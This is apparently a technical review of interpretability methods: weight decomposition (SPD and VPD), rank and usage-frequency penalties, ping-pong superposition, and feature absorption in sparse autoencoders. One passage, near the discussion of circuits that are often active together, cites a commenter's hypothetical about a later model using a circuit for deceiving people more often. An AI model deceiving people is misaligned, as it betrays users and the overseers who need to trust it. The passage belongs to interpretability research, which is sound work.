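SPD's penalty on causal importance doesn't favor keeping A and B separate either, as Bushnaq and colleagues show. Suppose the network needs A at 30 positions in a batch and B at 20, including 5 where it needs both. Two separate pieces then have an importance of 1 at 30 and 20 positions, for a total of 50. The network needs a merged piece wherever it needs A or B, which is 45 positions. If it never needed both at the same position, the totals would be equal. Otherwise merging lowers the penalty, so training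 slightly favors combining unrelated circuits whenever the result still has rank one.

Two circuits that share a piece can still produce different outputs if later layers receive information from elsewhere about which circuit should process the input. One hand-designed network works entirely this way.

### Ping pong superposition

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Alex Gibson, 2025), also titled *block structured computation in superposition*, describes how to fit many small networks, or circuits, into one larger network when exactly one of them has to run on each input. It divides a layer's neurons into blocks, each as wide as one small circuit, and assigns every circuit a pair of blocks (i, j). With 8 blocks there are 64 pairs, so 64 circuits share the space that 8 would fill side by side.

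The input includes codes for i and j, which tell the network which circuit to run.

1. The network loads the data into block i.
2. The code for j adds a large negative number to every block in the next layer except block j. The ReLUs set all of those blocks to zero.
3. The weights from block i to block j, which belong to this circuit alone, compute the circuit's first layer. The code for i supplies the biases.
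4. The next layer does the same in the opposite direction, from block j back to block i, and the data keep bouncing between the two blocks until the circuit is finished.

Because the unused blocks are exactly zero, the circuits don't interfere with one another. A circuit with L layers needs L + 2 layers in the larger network, since loading the data takes one layer and unloading it takes another.

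Bushnaq and colleagues use a version with 64 circuits in layers of width 21 as a clear example of how rank fails. Gibson's formula gives a width of 19 if each block is a single neuron, with 8 neurons for the blocks, 8 for one code and 3 for the other. The two-neuron difference doesn't affect the argument.

In the version with one-neuron blocks, the connections between the 8 blocks of one layer and the 8 blocks of the next form an 8 × 8 matrix, and each circuit uses one entry. The natural decomposition therefore has 64 pieces, each with one nonzero weight and rank one. But the eight circuits that start from the same neuron occupy a single column, and a column on its own also has rank one. The matrix can therefore also be split into eight rank-one columns, or into eight rank-one rows, each of which groups the circuits that end at the same neuron.

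Suppose the starting neuron holds the value 3 and its weights to the eight neurons of the next layer are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. Multiplying by this column of weights gives 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 24. If the input requires the fourth circuit, a bias of −1,000 on the other seven neurons sets them to zero and only the 12 remains. The network then uses only one of the column's eight weights, so removing the other seven wholly or partly would not change the output.

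Every input needs exactly one piece of rank one, whether the decomposition has 64 pieces or eight. The number of active pieces, their rank and the importance penalty are therefore identical, and the strict ablation rule holds in both cases. The decompositions differ in how often the network needs each piece: at one input in 64 for a single weight and one in eight for a column, if all the circuits are equally common. (Bushnaq and colleagues added their penalty on usage frequency to make training prefer the finer split.)

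The problem grows with the size of the blocks. Gibson tested an earlier version of the design with 16,384 random circuits, each eight neurons wide, in a network 1,280 neurons wide. Each circuit uses an 8 × 8 matrix, which has rank 8 if the weights are random. The 128 circuits that start from one block together form a 1,024 × 8 matrix, whose rank also cannot exceed 8, so adding 127 unrelated circuits to the first doesn't raise the rank. Gibson tested only one-layer networks, which is enough to check the design because the output has the same format as the input.

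Nobody has shown that trained networks use this design, and its assumptions are strong. Only one circuit may run at a time, and the input has to specify which one. Commenters on the post worried that the input could carry a code for the circuit's weights, with the network acting as a general-purpose emulator that runs whatever circuit it receives. The network's weights would then contain no separate circuits to find. One commenter suggested a partial fix, which was to consider only circuits that are very deep compared with the network's width.

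### Two jobs, separated by sign

In VPD decompositions of trained networks, Bushnaq and colleagues also saw subcomponents that seemed to take part in several unrelated computations, usually two. Which computation a subcomponent took part in depended on whether the incoming activations pointed strongly along its input direction or strongly against it.

A short calculation explains why a single piece can do two jobs in this way. The calculation is original here and doesn't come from the VPD paper. Take a rank-one piece u vᵀ that feeds a layer of neurons. It reads one number from the input, z = v·x, and sends u_i z to neuron i, which adds its bias b_i and applies a ReLU. If the matrix after the neurons is also a rank-one piece, with input direction c and output direction a, the output is

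a Σ_i c_i ReLU(u_i z + b_i).

With all the biases at zero, a neuron with positive u_i responds only when z is positive, and a neuron with negative u_i responds only when z is negative. The output is then

- a z × (the sum of c_i u_i over the neurons with positive u_i) when z is positive;
- a z × (the sum of c_i u_i over the neurons with negative u_i) when z is negative.

The two sums involve different neurons, so training can set them independently. For example, four neurons with u = (1, 2, −1, −3) and c = (1, 1, 2, 0) output 3a at z = 1 and 2a at z = −1. A purely linear network that outputs 3a at z = 1 would have to output −3a at z = −1.

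So far the two jobs differ only in strength, because the output always lies along a. If the second matrix has higher rank, the jobs can be unrelated. One piece of that matrix might read only from the neurons with positive u_i and write a direction associated with dates, while another reads only from the other neurons and writes a direction associated with brackets. The single piece u vᵀ in the first matrix is then part of both circuits.

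A better decomposition has only rank-one pieces. Let u₊ contain the positive entries of u and u₋ the negative entries, with zeros elsewhere. Then u₊vᵀ and u₋vᵀ add up to the original piece. When z is positive, u₋vᵀ only pushes its neurons further below zero, where the ReLU removes its contribution, so scaling it by any factor doesn't change the output. When z is negative, the same is true of u₊vᵀ. The network needs only one of the two pieces at a time, so a penalty on importance alone is the same with or without the split.

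This fits the observation but doesn't prove that the trained subcomponents worked this way. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. GELU and ReLU behave alike when a neuron's input is far from zero, so the two slopes should be clearest when z is strongly positive or negative. Bushnaq and colleagues reported the two jobs in those same ranges.

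### More than two jobs

Biases allow much more complicated behavior, because each neuron can then bend the curve of output against z at its own point, z = −b_i/u_i. For example, the three-neuron sum

ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − 1) + ReLU(z − 2)

is zero below z = 0, rises to 1 at z = 1, falls back to zero at z = 2 and stays there. It is a detector for values of z between 0 and 2. A layer with 3,072 neurons has room for 1,024 such detectors side by side, and if the next matrix has high enough rank, each detector can write its own output. The first matrix would still have rank one, although the two matrices and the neurons between them would amount to a table with 1,024 entries. Noise in z would probably keep a trained network from using anything like that number, but rank doesn't set the limit.

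In a network with many pieces, a neuron's input also includes contributions from the other active pieces. These contributions act like biases that change from one input to the next. The same rank-one piece may therefore have a strong effect at one position and none at another, depending on which other pieces are active.

Rank-one subcomponents can also produce detailed behavior through attention. In the language model, the attention score between two positions is a sum of contributions from pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. Each contribution is the product of one number from each position and a factor that depends on the distance between the positions. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which makes this factor a sum of waves over distance. In the standard version of this encoding, a head of 128 dimensions has 64 different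 wavelengths, so the factor for a single pair can vary with distance in quite a complicated way.

One such pair in the model's second layer has a strong positive factor at short distances and a weak or negative one at longer distances. Bushnaq and colleagues found this pattern in several attention heads and linked the pair to the layer's tendency to attend to recent tokens. Both subcomponents have rank one, but rank does not measure the shape of the curve they produce together.

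### Measuring interactions at the neurons

If every subcomponent could change the effect of every other, knowing them separately would explain little about a layer. Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to measure how much they interact. For each pair of subcomponents in a matrix that feeds neurons, they multiplied two ratios to get an interaction score.

- Weight overlap compares how strongly the two subcomponents connect to the same neurons with how strongly the first one connects to its own neurons.
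- Activation overlap compares how strongly they are active at the same positions with how strongly the first one is active overall, counting activity only where it is causally important.

A subcomponent's score with itself is always 1. If its score with another subcomponent is far below 1, that other subcomponent has little influence on the neurons when the first is active.

Suppose subcomponent P has weights (1, 1, 0, 0) to four neurons and Q has weights (0, 1, 1, 0). They share one of P's two neurons, so the weight overlap is ½. If P's activity at four positions is (2, 2, 0, 0) and Q's is (0, 1, 1, 0), the activation overlap from P's side is 2/8, or ¼, and the score is ½ × ¼ = ⅛. From Q's side, the activation overlap is 2/2, or 1, and the score is ½ × 1 = ½. The scores differ because P is more active than Q, so P influences the neurons more than Q does where both are active.

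In the model's first layer, most scores were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between subcomponents that the grouping procedure had already put in the same component. Many others involved a small set of subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. The second layer had an especially large number of interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may be another sign that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". It also has only 848 subcomponents in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the other layers.

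They give a theoretical reason to expect few interactions between unrelated circuits. If the same neurons help recall which city the Eiffel Tower is in and do arithmetic with months, any interaction between the two circuits risks making one answer wrong, so training should discourage it. They also suspect that their method favors pieces that interact little, because it is hard to remove many pieces freely if they all affect one another.

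The results are encouraging, but Bushnaq and colleagues call the score crude, and it doesn't measure how much an interaction changes the model's output. It also ignores the signs of weights and activations and uses only their sizes. If two pieces send 3 and 5 to the same ReLU, the result is 8, the sum of their separate effects. If they send 3 and −5, the result is 0, although their separate effects add up to 3. The score treats these cases alike, but only the second is a nonlinear interaction.

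The score also can't show when a single piece does two unrelated things. Every piece has a score of 1 with itself, whether it does the same thing for all values of z or one thing for positive values and something unrelated for negative ones. A layer could therefore have very low scores between its pieces and still contain many that ought to be split.

### What rank does measure

Rank measures exactly how many independent numbers pass through a matrix, which is narrower than measuring how much computation is done. A rank-one piece that reads a vector of 768 numbers passes on a single number and ignores changes in 767 independent directions. No ReLU or later layer can recover the discarded information from that number, however complicated the rest of the network is. The amount of computation, however, depends on what later layers do with the number.

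Gibson's post uses rank in this way to work out how long the block codes must be. With eight blocks, the code for the starting block must supply the right bias for each of 64 circuits. These biases form an 8 × 8 table that the designer may fill with any numbers, so in general the table has rank 8. A binary code for eight blocks has only three digits, and a matrix with three inputs has rank at most 3, so it cannot produce an arbitrary table, even with a fixed bias added to each neuron. The code must therefore have eight entries, one for each block.

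The code for the destination block only has to switch off the seven other blocks, and three binary digits are enough to do that. Each block has its own three-digit label and receives a large negative number for every digit of the code that differs from it. The number of differing digits is a weighted sum of the code's digits plus a constant, so a matrix of rank 3 and a fixed set of biases can compute it. A more direct design uses an eight-entry code and sends the same large negative number to every block except the chosen one, which takes a matrix of rank 8 if there are no fixed biases. Both designs switch off the same blocks, so even as a measure of the numbers passing through, rank depends on both the job and how the network does it.

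Many sets of rank-one pieces can add up to the same matrix, and rank doesn't help to choose between them. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, therefore describe a component by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the contexts in which it is active. Their method learns features in the network's activations and uses each feature to switch one rank-one component on or off.

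They compared this method with VPD on one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. Both methods used 36,864 rank-one components, with an average of 32 active per token. They then gave a language model four examples that activated one component and one example from a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time for the new method's components and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, for VPD's. The overlap between the tokens that activated two different components averaged 0.03 for the new method and 0.44 for VPD.

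The two sets of components had the same rank and the same average number in use, but one set was far easier to recognise. The test measures how coherent a component's activating examples look to a language model, not how much computation the component does. VPD's poor score may also reflect the difficulty of applying it to a larger model, because its components did much better on the same kind of test in the four-layer model for which Bushnaq and colleagues developed it. Cao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the source of the training signal, which in VPD is partly a component's effect on the model's final output, many layers away. Their method instead compares the result with the output of the matrix itself.

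## Penalising how often a component is used

Neither a limit on rank nor a penalty on active subcomponents pushes training to separate two unrelated circuits if their sum still has rank one. In VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues make the penalty on a subcomponent grow faster than the number of positions at which the network needs it. This favors two rarely needed subcomponents over one that does both jobs. VPD also searches for harmful ablations, in addition to using random ones as SPD does.

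### Searching for the worst ablation

VPD keeps most of SPD's procedure, in which a subcomponent with importance g gets the factor

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is between 0 and 1. SPD draws r at random. VPD does this too, but it also looks for the values of r that do the most damage, by repeatedly moving each one in whichever direction makes the output worse.

Random draws can miss serious faults because small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unneeded still affect the same output, with 50 adding 0.01 each and 50 subtracting 0.01 each. With random factors, the total error is typically about 0.03. A deliberate search can keep all the positive effects and remove all the negative ones, which gives an error of 0.5.

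But an unlimited search would be too strict, because small leaks of this kind are a normal by-product of superposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues would still call those 100 subcomponents unneeded. When they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use one set of factors for all the texts in a batch. This stops it from exploiting leaks that differ from text to text, while still letting it find a fault that affects many texts. Training uses a search that needs less computation, which carries its factors over from one batch to the next and improves them in three small steps each time.

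### The cost of one subcomponent

Let s be the number of positions in a batch at which the network needs a subcomponent, assuming that every importance is either 0 or 1. The subcomponent then adds

s + β s log₂(1 + s)

to the penalty, which VPD divides by the number of positions in the batch. The s on its own is the importance penalty inherited from SPD. The rest is the frequency penalty, and Bushnaq and colleagues set its weight β to 0.5. Because of the logarithm, doubling s more than doubles the cost.

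A subcomponent that does two jobs, A and B, and that the network needs at 8 positions has a penalty of 8 + 0.5 × 8 × log₂ 9, or about 20.7. The table compares this with the penalty for using separate subcomponents for A and B, which depends on how many positions need both.

| Decomposition | Positions that need both jobs | Importance penalty alone | With the frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece, needed at 8 positions | any number | 8 | 20.7 |
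| Two pieces, needed at 4 and 4 | 0 | 8 | 17.3 |
| Two pieces, needed at 5 and 4 | 1 | 9 | 20.1 |
| Two pieces, needed at 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 22.9 |

As before, splitting the piece never lowers the total penalty when only importance is penalised. With the frequency penalty, the split has a lower total when the jobs share at most one position, but the single piece has a lower total when they share two.

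A split that lowers the penalty succeeds only if the pieces still add up to the original weights and can be removed when they aren't needed. For example, one can't divide a subcomponent that does the same thing at every position into one piece for odd positions and another for even positions. Each piece would have to equal the whole subcomponent, so the two would add up to twice the original weights.

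Importances between 0 and 1 complicate the count. Like SPD, VPD raises each importance to a power p before summing, and it lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.3 therefore counts as 0.09 of a use at the start and 0.62 at the end.

### How batch size enters the penalty

Because s is a raw count, it depends on how much text is in a batch. VPD used batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or 32,768 positions. A subcomponent needed at 2% of positions has an s of about 655, so the penalty per use is 1 + 0.5 × log₂ 656, or about 5.7. Doubling the batch size would raise the penalty per use to about 6.2, even though the weights and the usage frequency stay the same.

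Bushnaq and colleagues started from a penalty proportional to f log₂ f, where f is the usage frequency. They point out that replacing f with the raw count inside the logarithm only adds a multiple of the importance penalty. With 32,768 positions, whose base-two logarithm is 15, the cost per position is approximately

f + 0.5 f log₂(32,768 f) = 8.5 f + 0.5 f log₂ f

for any subcomponent that the network needs many times per batch. The importance penalty has a nominal weight of 1, but its effective weight is 8.5, and 7.5 of that comes from the size of the batch.

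Adjusting the importance weight can keep the combined penalty the same when the batch size changes, but only within limits. Going from 64 texts to 256 would require lowering that weight from 1 to 0, and any larger batch would require a negative weight. Writing the formula in terms of frequency would avoid the problem. The paper also warns that a higher frequency weight may require a lower importance weight, which reflects the same link between the two penalties.

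Batch size also affects which splits lower the penalty. Suppose the network needs a subcomponent at 2% of positions. Splitting it into two equally common pieces lowers the penalty if fewer than about 8% of those positions need both pieces. In a batch one-sixteenth the size, the limit would be about 12%.

The penalty does little to encourage splitting very rare subcomponents. If a subcomponent is used only once in a batch, the penalty for that use is 1.5, whether the subcomponent does one job or ten. If it does ten unrelated jobs, each needed at one position in a million, two of its uses would rarely fall in the same batch, so splitting it would barely lower the penalty.

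### The precision argument

Bushnaq and colleagues say they found the form of the penalty largely by trial and error. They also offer a theoretical reason for the logarithm, arguing that a frequently needed subcomponent must be stored more precisely.

1. Storing a number with b bits gives a rounding error δ proportional to 2⁻ᵇ, so each additional bit halves the error.
2. At every position that needs the subcomponent, this error adds aδⁿ to the error in the model's output, for some constants a and n. At other positions it adds nothing.
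3. Over the whole batch, the added error is s × aδⁿ. Keeping it below a fixed limit ε requires at least (1/n) log₂ s bits, plus a constant.
4. If one counts those bits again each time the network needs the subcomponent, the total includes a term proportional to s log₂ s.

If the decomposition reproduces the output almost exactly, n should be 2, because the output error is close to its minimum before any rounding. A subcomponent needed four times as often would then require one more bit for each of its numbers.

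The second step assumes that rounding does no harm where the network doesn't need the subcomponent. This is reasonable for an error that only rescales the subcomponent, since the ablation tests allow any rescaling there. But rounding also changes the direction that a subcomponent reads. Suppose it reads along (0.8, 0.6) and the input is (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles, so it reads zero. Rounding the first vector to the nearest quarter gives (0.75, 0.5), which reads 0.05 from the same input. A rarely used subcomponent may therefore need high precision to avoid disturbing all the positions where the network doesn't need it.

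The argument also assumes that an error of a given size does equal harm in every subcomponent. If errors in one subcomponent do 16 times as much harm per use, that subcomponent needs two more bits when n is 2, the same increase as if it were used 16 times as often. Bushnaq and colleagues write that subcomponents differ continuously in how much they affect the output. Subcomponents also vary in size. One from a 768 by 768 attention matrix consists of two vectors with 1,536 numbers in total, while one from a 768 by 3,072 matrix has 3,840, but the penalty does not depend on size.

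A more serious problem is that the derivation gives every subcomponent the same error limit, so splitting one subcomponent into two doubles the total error allowed. For example, suppose the harm per use is 4⁻ᵇ, where b is the number of bits per number, and the limit is 1/32. A subcomponent needed at 8 positions then requires 4 bits per number, because 8 × 4⁻⁴ = 1/32. Splitting it into two pieces, each needed at 4 positions, reduces this to 3.5 bits but raises the combined error to 1/16. If the pieces have to share the original limit, each is allowed an error of 1/64 and again needs 4 bits per number.

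The same thing happens when the frequencies are unequal. If we divide a fixed total error among the subcomponents in proportion to how often each is used, they all need the same precision. The description length of the active subcomponents then depends only on how many are active, as it does with the importance penalty alone.

Counting a subcomponent's bits every time it is used is also a choice. If each subcomponent is instead transmitted once and referred back to afterwards, the single piece in this example takes 4 bits per number and the two separate pieces take 7 in total. The precision argument therefore gives the f log₂ f form only if the error limits are equal and the bits are counted at every use, and the derivation doesn't justify the equal error limits.

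### Results on a small language model

VPD split 24 of the language model's matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. These matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights, and the rest are in the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors. By the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents had an average importance above one in a million, and the network needed an average of 205 at each position.

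These counts depend on the network that predicts the importances, a transformer that reads the model's activations at all positions of a text, including later ones. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model itself has.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the subcomponents' next-token prediction loss under several ways of scaling them. They also compared each loss with the original model's training curve to find how much of its training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

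| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with random factors for those not fully needed | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The compute figures exaggerate small differences in loss, because a model improves slowly late in training. A rise of only 0.01 corresponds to losing 18% of the compute. The last two rows suggest that subcomponents with importances between 0 and 0.5 contribute fairly little, which supports the objection that subcomponents are not equally sensitive to errors.

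The deliberate search for harmful ablations produced much larger errors. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. At 320 steps, scaling supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore makes the model confidently wrong, with a larger error than if it assigned every token equal probability. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this result and describes the scalability and mechanistic interpretation of parameter decomposition as still under evaluation.

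Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they think decompositions could be substantially more robust. They have no satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough. The amount also matters for the frequency penalty, because training can lower the penalty either by separating unrelated jobs or by wrongly marking needed subcomponents as unneeded. Only the ablation tests prevent this mislabelling, so usage frequencies are trustworthy only if those tests are strong enough.

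Many of the resulting subcomponents have recognisable roles. In the second layer's attention, one is active on the word "it", another on newlines and end-of-text markers, and another on words for position in time, such as "December" and "2002". Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's emoticon predictions by editing the output direction of a single subcomponent. They rarely needed to group subcomponents to interpret them.

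### More capacity and a missing control

A penalty that rewards rarity might keep dividing mechanisms into narrower ones whenever spare subcomponents are available. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction error were about the same.

One of the four runs in this comparison is the main decomposition, for which the paper elsewhere reports 9,972 subcomponents in use. The capacity test gives a lower count because it requires a subcomponent to activate at least once per million tokens, while the higher figure requires an average importance above one in a million. The flat line is good evidence that VPD doesn't simply fill its available capacity. The absolute number of mechanisms is less certain, since changing the definition of "in use"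 lowers the count by about a third.

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for split subcomponents directly, by comparing output directions between runs of different sizes. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. However, even between runs of the same size with different random starting points, the best match for a subcomponent's output direction had an average similarity of only 0.48. A typical subcomponent might therefore have no match at all, whether or not the larger run had split it. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.13, so the agreement between runs is real but limited. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

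None of the listed runs leaves out the frequency penalty. One run removes only the adversarial search, and it showed that the search greatly improves results when the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are almost entirely removed. The list also includes repeats from different starting points, the capacity tests, and a run with an extra objective for the model's internal activations.

The evidence for the frequency penalty is informal. Bushnaq and colleagues saw subcomponents with two unrelated jobs in some decompositions, and they warn that too low a frequency weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents with more mixed meanings. They don't report how many subcomponents with two unrelated jobs remained in the main decomposition, or how many there would have been without the penalty, so the quality of the final decomposition doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to it.

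### Simple operations that the network always needs

The query and key pieces that direct the second layer's attention to recent tokens do one of the simplest things an attention layer can do. Removing the query piece greatly reduces that attention. The network needs the query piece at 96.7% of positions and the key piece at 99.8%.

Under the published settings, each use of the key piece adds 8.5 to the penalty, and the piece is used so often that its average per position is also about 8.5. A rank-one piece that feeds many neurons with different thresholds has a more intricate role, but the network might need it at only one position in 10,000. It would then be used about three times per batch, and each use would add about 2, for an average of 0.0002 per position. As a measure of complexity, the penalty would make the simple key piece about 40,000 times as complex as the intricate one. Most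 of that difference comes from adding up the uses, which the importance penalty also does, and the logarithm contributes another factor of four.

The difference in penalty matters less during training than the comparison suggests, because a penalty affects the result only when there are alternatives. VPD found the previous-token pieces despite their high penalty because no set of pieces with a lower penalty does the same job. The penalty may still slightly affect borderline cases, since a constantly needed piece must improve the output about four times as much per use as the rare one to be worth keeping.

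Frequency can also mislead when one operation can be divided in several ways. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* discusses a similar penalty for methods that describe a network's activations with a few active features, and a commenter on the post called the penalty unprincipled. Frequently active features might be directions within a larger space that the network uses all the time. Splitting them into rarer features could make them look more interpretable while making the description less faithful to how the network works. The same could happen to a high-rank operation in VPD, where the penalty favors whichever rank-one pieces are inactive most often.

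### Circuits that are often active together

A reader commenting on Bushnaq and colleagues' forum post about VPD worried that the most important circuits might be useful at many positions. For example, a circuit for deceiving people could be rare in ordinary training text but active much more often in a later, deceptive version of the model. One of the paper's authors replied that VPD can find constantly needed components, as the previous-token pieces show, but would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the network needed them all at every position. For circuits that are often active but not always together, the author expected separation to lower the training loss, although it might be hard to find in practice.

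The cost formula supports this reply only in some cases. Suppose the network needs circuits A and B independently, each at half of all positions, so that 75% of positions need at least one. If the circuits have different input and output directions, a bad decomposition might consist of two pieces that each mix A and B. The network would need each piece at 75% of positions, for a total cost of 12.4 per position. Separating the circuits lowers this to 8.0, as the author expected.

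But if A and B share an input or output direction, one rank-one piece can contain both. Its penalty is 6.2 per position, less than for the two separate circuits. With VPD's batch size and weights, separating two such independent circuits lowers the total penalty only if the network needs each at fewer than about 12% of positions. Above that, merging them reduces the importance penalty by more than it increases the frequency penalty. A higher β would raise the limit, but it would also increase the pressure to mark subcomponents as unneeded.

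### Later tests of VPD

The closest follow-up, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), decomposes only the parts of a model that process chosen texts and leaves everything else in a single high-rank component. Sharkey also worked on VPD, so the study isn't fully independent. Vigouroux and Sharkey used the same 67-million-weight model and looked for the mechanisms that process CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, with about 90 active per position, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had required.

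A model made of only those subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but predicted other kinds of text very poorly. Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also used on other text, so removing them all from the original model would also have harmed its predictions there. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore made a shortlist of subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely active elsewhere. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents made predictions worse on CSS and left those on other languages almost unchanged.

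Usage frequency helped show what a piece is for here, but only because the paper compared it across two kinds of text. A single overall frequency can't distinguish a piece specific to CSS from an equally rare piece for something else. The method could also miss mechanisms when the model has several redundant ways of doing a task, since a few of them may be enough to reproduce the output. The paper notes that this problem is also unresolved for full decompositions.

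In a smaller test, they decomposed the model on two lines of Python code, separately and together. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 closely matched subcomponents from the separate ones. They then applied the method to a 12-layer model and swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents. The model began to complete each line with the other line's abbreviation, with little effect on other text. This is stronger evidence than reconstruction error, because training had not optimised the subcomponents for such a swap.

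The hackathon project *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* adjusts the 67-million-weight model through VPD's published subcomponents. Adjusting only the subcomponent whose description mentioned German exclusively gave better performance than adjusting several. This exploratory result suggests that editing one narrow subcomponent can work better than editing a group of broader ones.

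In the less favorable outside comparison, Cao and colleagues found that VPD's subcomponents were active on heavily overlapping sets of tokens. The frequency penalty does not directly prevent such overlap, because it depends only on how often the network needs each subcomponent. Two subcomponents needed at 8 positions each receive the same penalty whether or not those positions overlap. When Cao and colleagues also trained VPD to reproduce the matrix's output, the subcomponents became more distinct and more interpretable, but the results were still worse than with their own method. Adding VPD's ablation objectives to their method had mixed or negative effects.

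## Counting active features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers penalised the number of parts in use (L0) when splitting a network's activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), before anyone tried to split its weights. They have trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4, so SAEs provide much more evidence about L0 as a measure of simplicity than parameter decomposition does. Much of that evidence concerns SAEs that reach a low L0 by misdescribing what the model represents.

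### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce the activations at one point in a language model. The hidden layer is much wider than the activation vector. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 numbers, and common SAE widths for that model are about 16,000 and 65,000. Each hidden unit, or latent, measures how far the vector points along one direction. If the result is high enough, the latent becomes active and adds a multiple of its output direction to the reconstruction. Together, the latents' output directions form the SAE's dictionary.

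Training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is often the sum of the latents' activations, known as L1, because L0, like rank, gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Other designs set L0 directly. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps K per input on average.

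The method assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction, called a feature, and that few features are present at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation vector might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Ideally, the SAE would have one latent for each of these features.

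Transcoders have the same structure as SAEs, but they predict a layer's output from its input, so researchers can use them in place of the layer.

### What a low count rewards

Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes independently, and every input contains one of each. An SAE with six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, needs two active latents per input. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination such as "red triangle", needs only one and reproduces the inputs equally well. Its L0 is therefore lower, even if the model never treats red triangles as a category. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature composition.

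Feature splitting removes general concepts from the dictionary. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a wider one has separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each narrower latent adds the direction common to all punctuation along with its own. Each token still needs only one active latent, and the reconstruction improves, but no latent represents punctuation in general, which may be the concept the model uses. L0 also doesn't account for the growth of the dictionary, although MDL-SAEs, a variant scored in bits, do include the extra bits needed to pick a latent from a longer list.

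Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size gives a definitive list of parts. Smaller dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain, but many latents in the larger ones are combinations of latents from the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues report that when they doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts.

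### A worked example of absorption

In feature absorption, a general latent stays in the dictionary but stops responding to some of the inputs it should detect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and showed why a sparsity penalty causes it.

Suppose the feature "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the feature "snake" has the direction (0, 1). The word "sun" then gives the vector (1, 0), and "snake" gives (1, 1) because it has both features. An SAE can describe the two words in either of the following ways.

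| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "S" latent reads along | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| "S" latent writes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "Snake" latent reads along | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| "Snake" latent writes | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active latents on "sun" | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on "snake" | 2 | 1 |

Both versions reproduce both words exactly. In the version with absorption, the "S" latent's value on "snake" is 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays off, and the "snake" latent adds both features to the reconstruction. If 25% of inputs start with S and 5% are the word "snake", absorption lowers the average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25. The "S" latent then misses a fifth of the inputs it should detect, but the reconstruction error doesn't change.

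Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for the L1 penalty. They let the degree of absorption δ vary from 0 to 1 and find that the penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ is the probability that only the general one is. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so more absorption always lowers the total. A penalty on usage frequency would favor absorption too, because it lowers the usage of the "S" latent from 25% to 20% and leaves that of the "snake" latent at 5%.

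An SAE trained on four artificial features recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the first absorbed the general feature. Absorption was partial if the general feature varied in strength. In one example, with both features at full strength, the general latent's activation was 0.22 instead of 1.

### The first-letter experiments

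Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B using a task with a known answer for every word. They gave the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's activations at that word. They then looked for the latents that best matched each probe in SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection released by Google DeepMind. Most letters had one or two clear candidates, but no SAE classified the words as well as the probes did.

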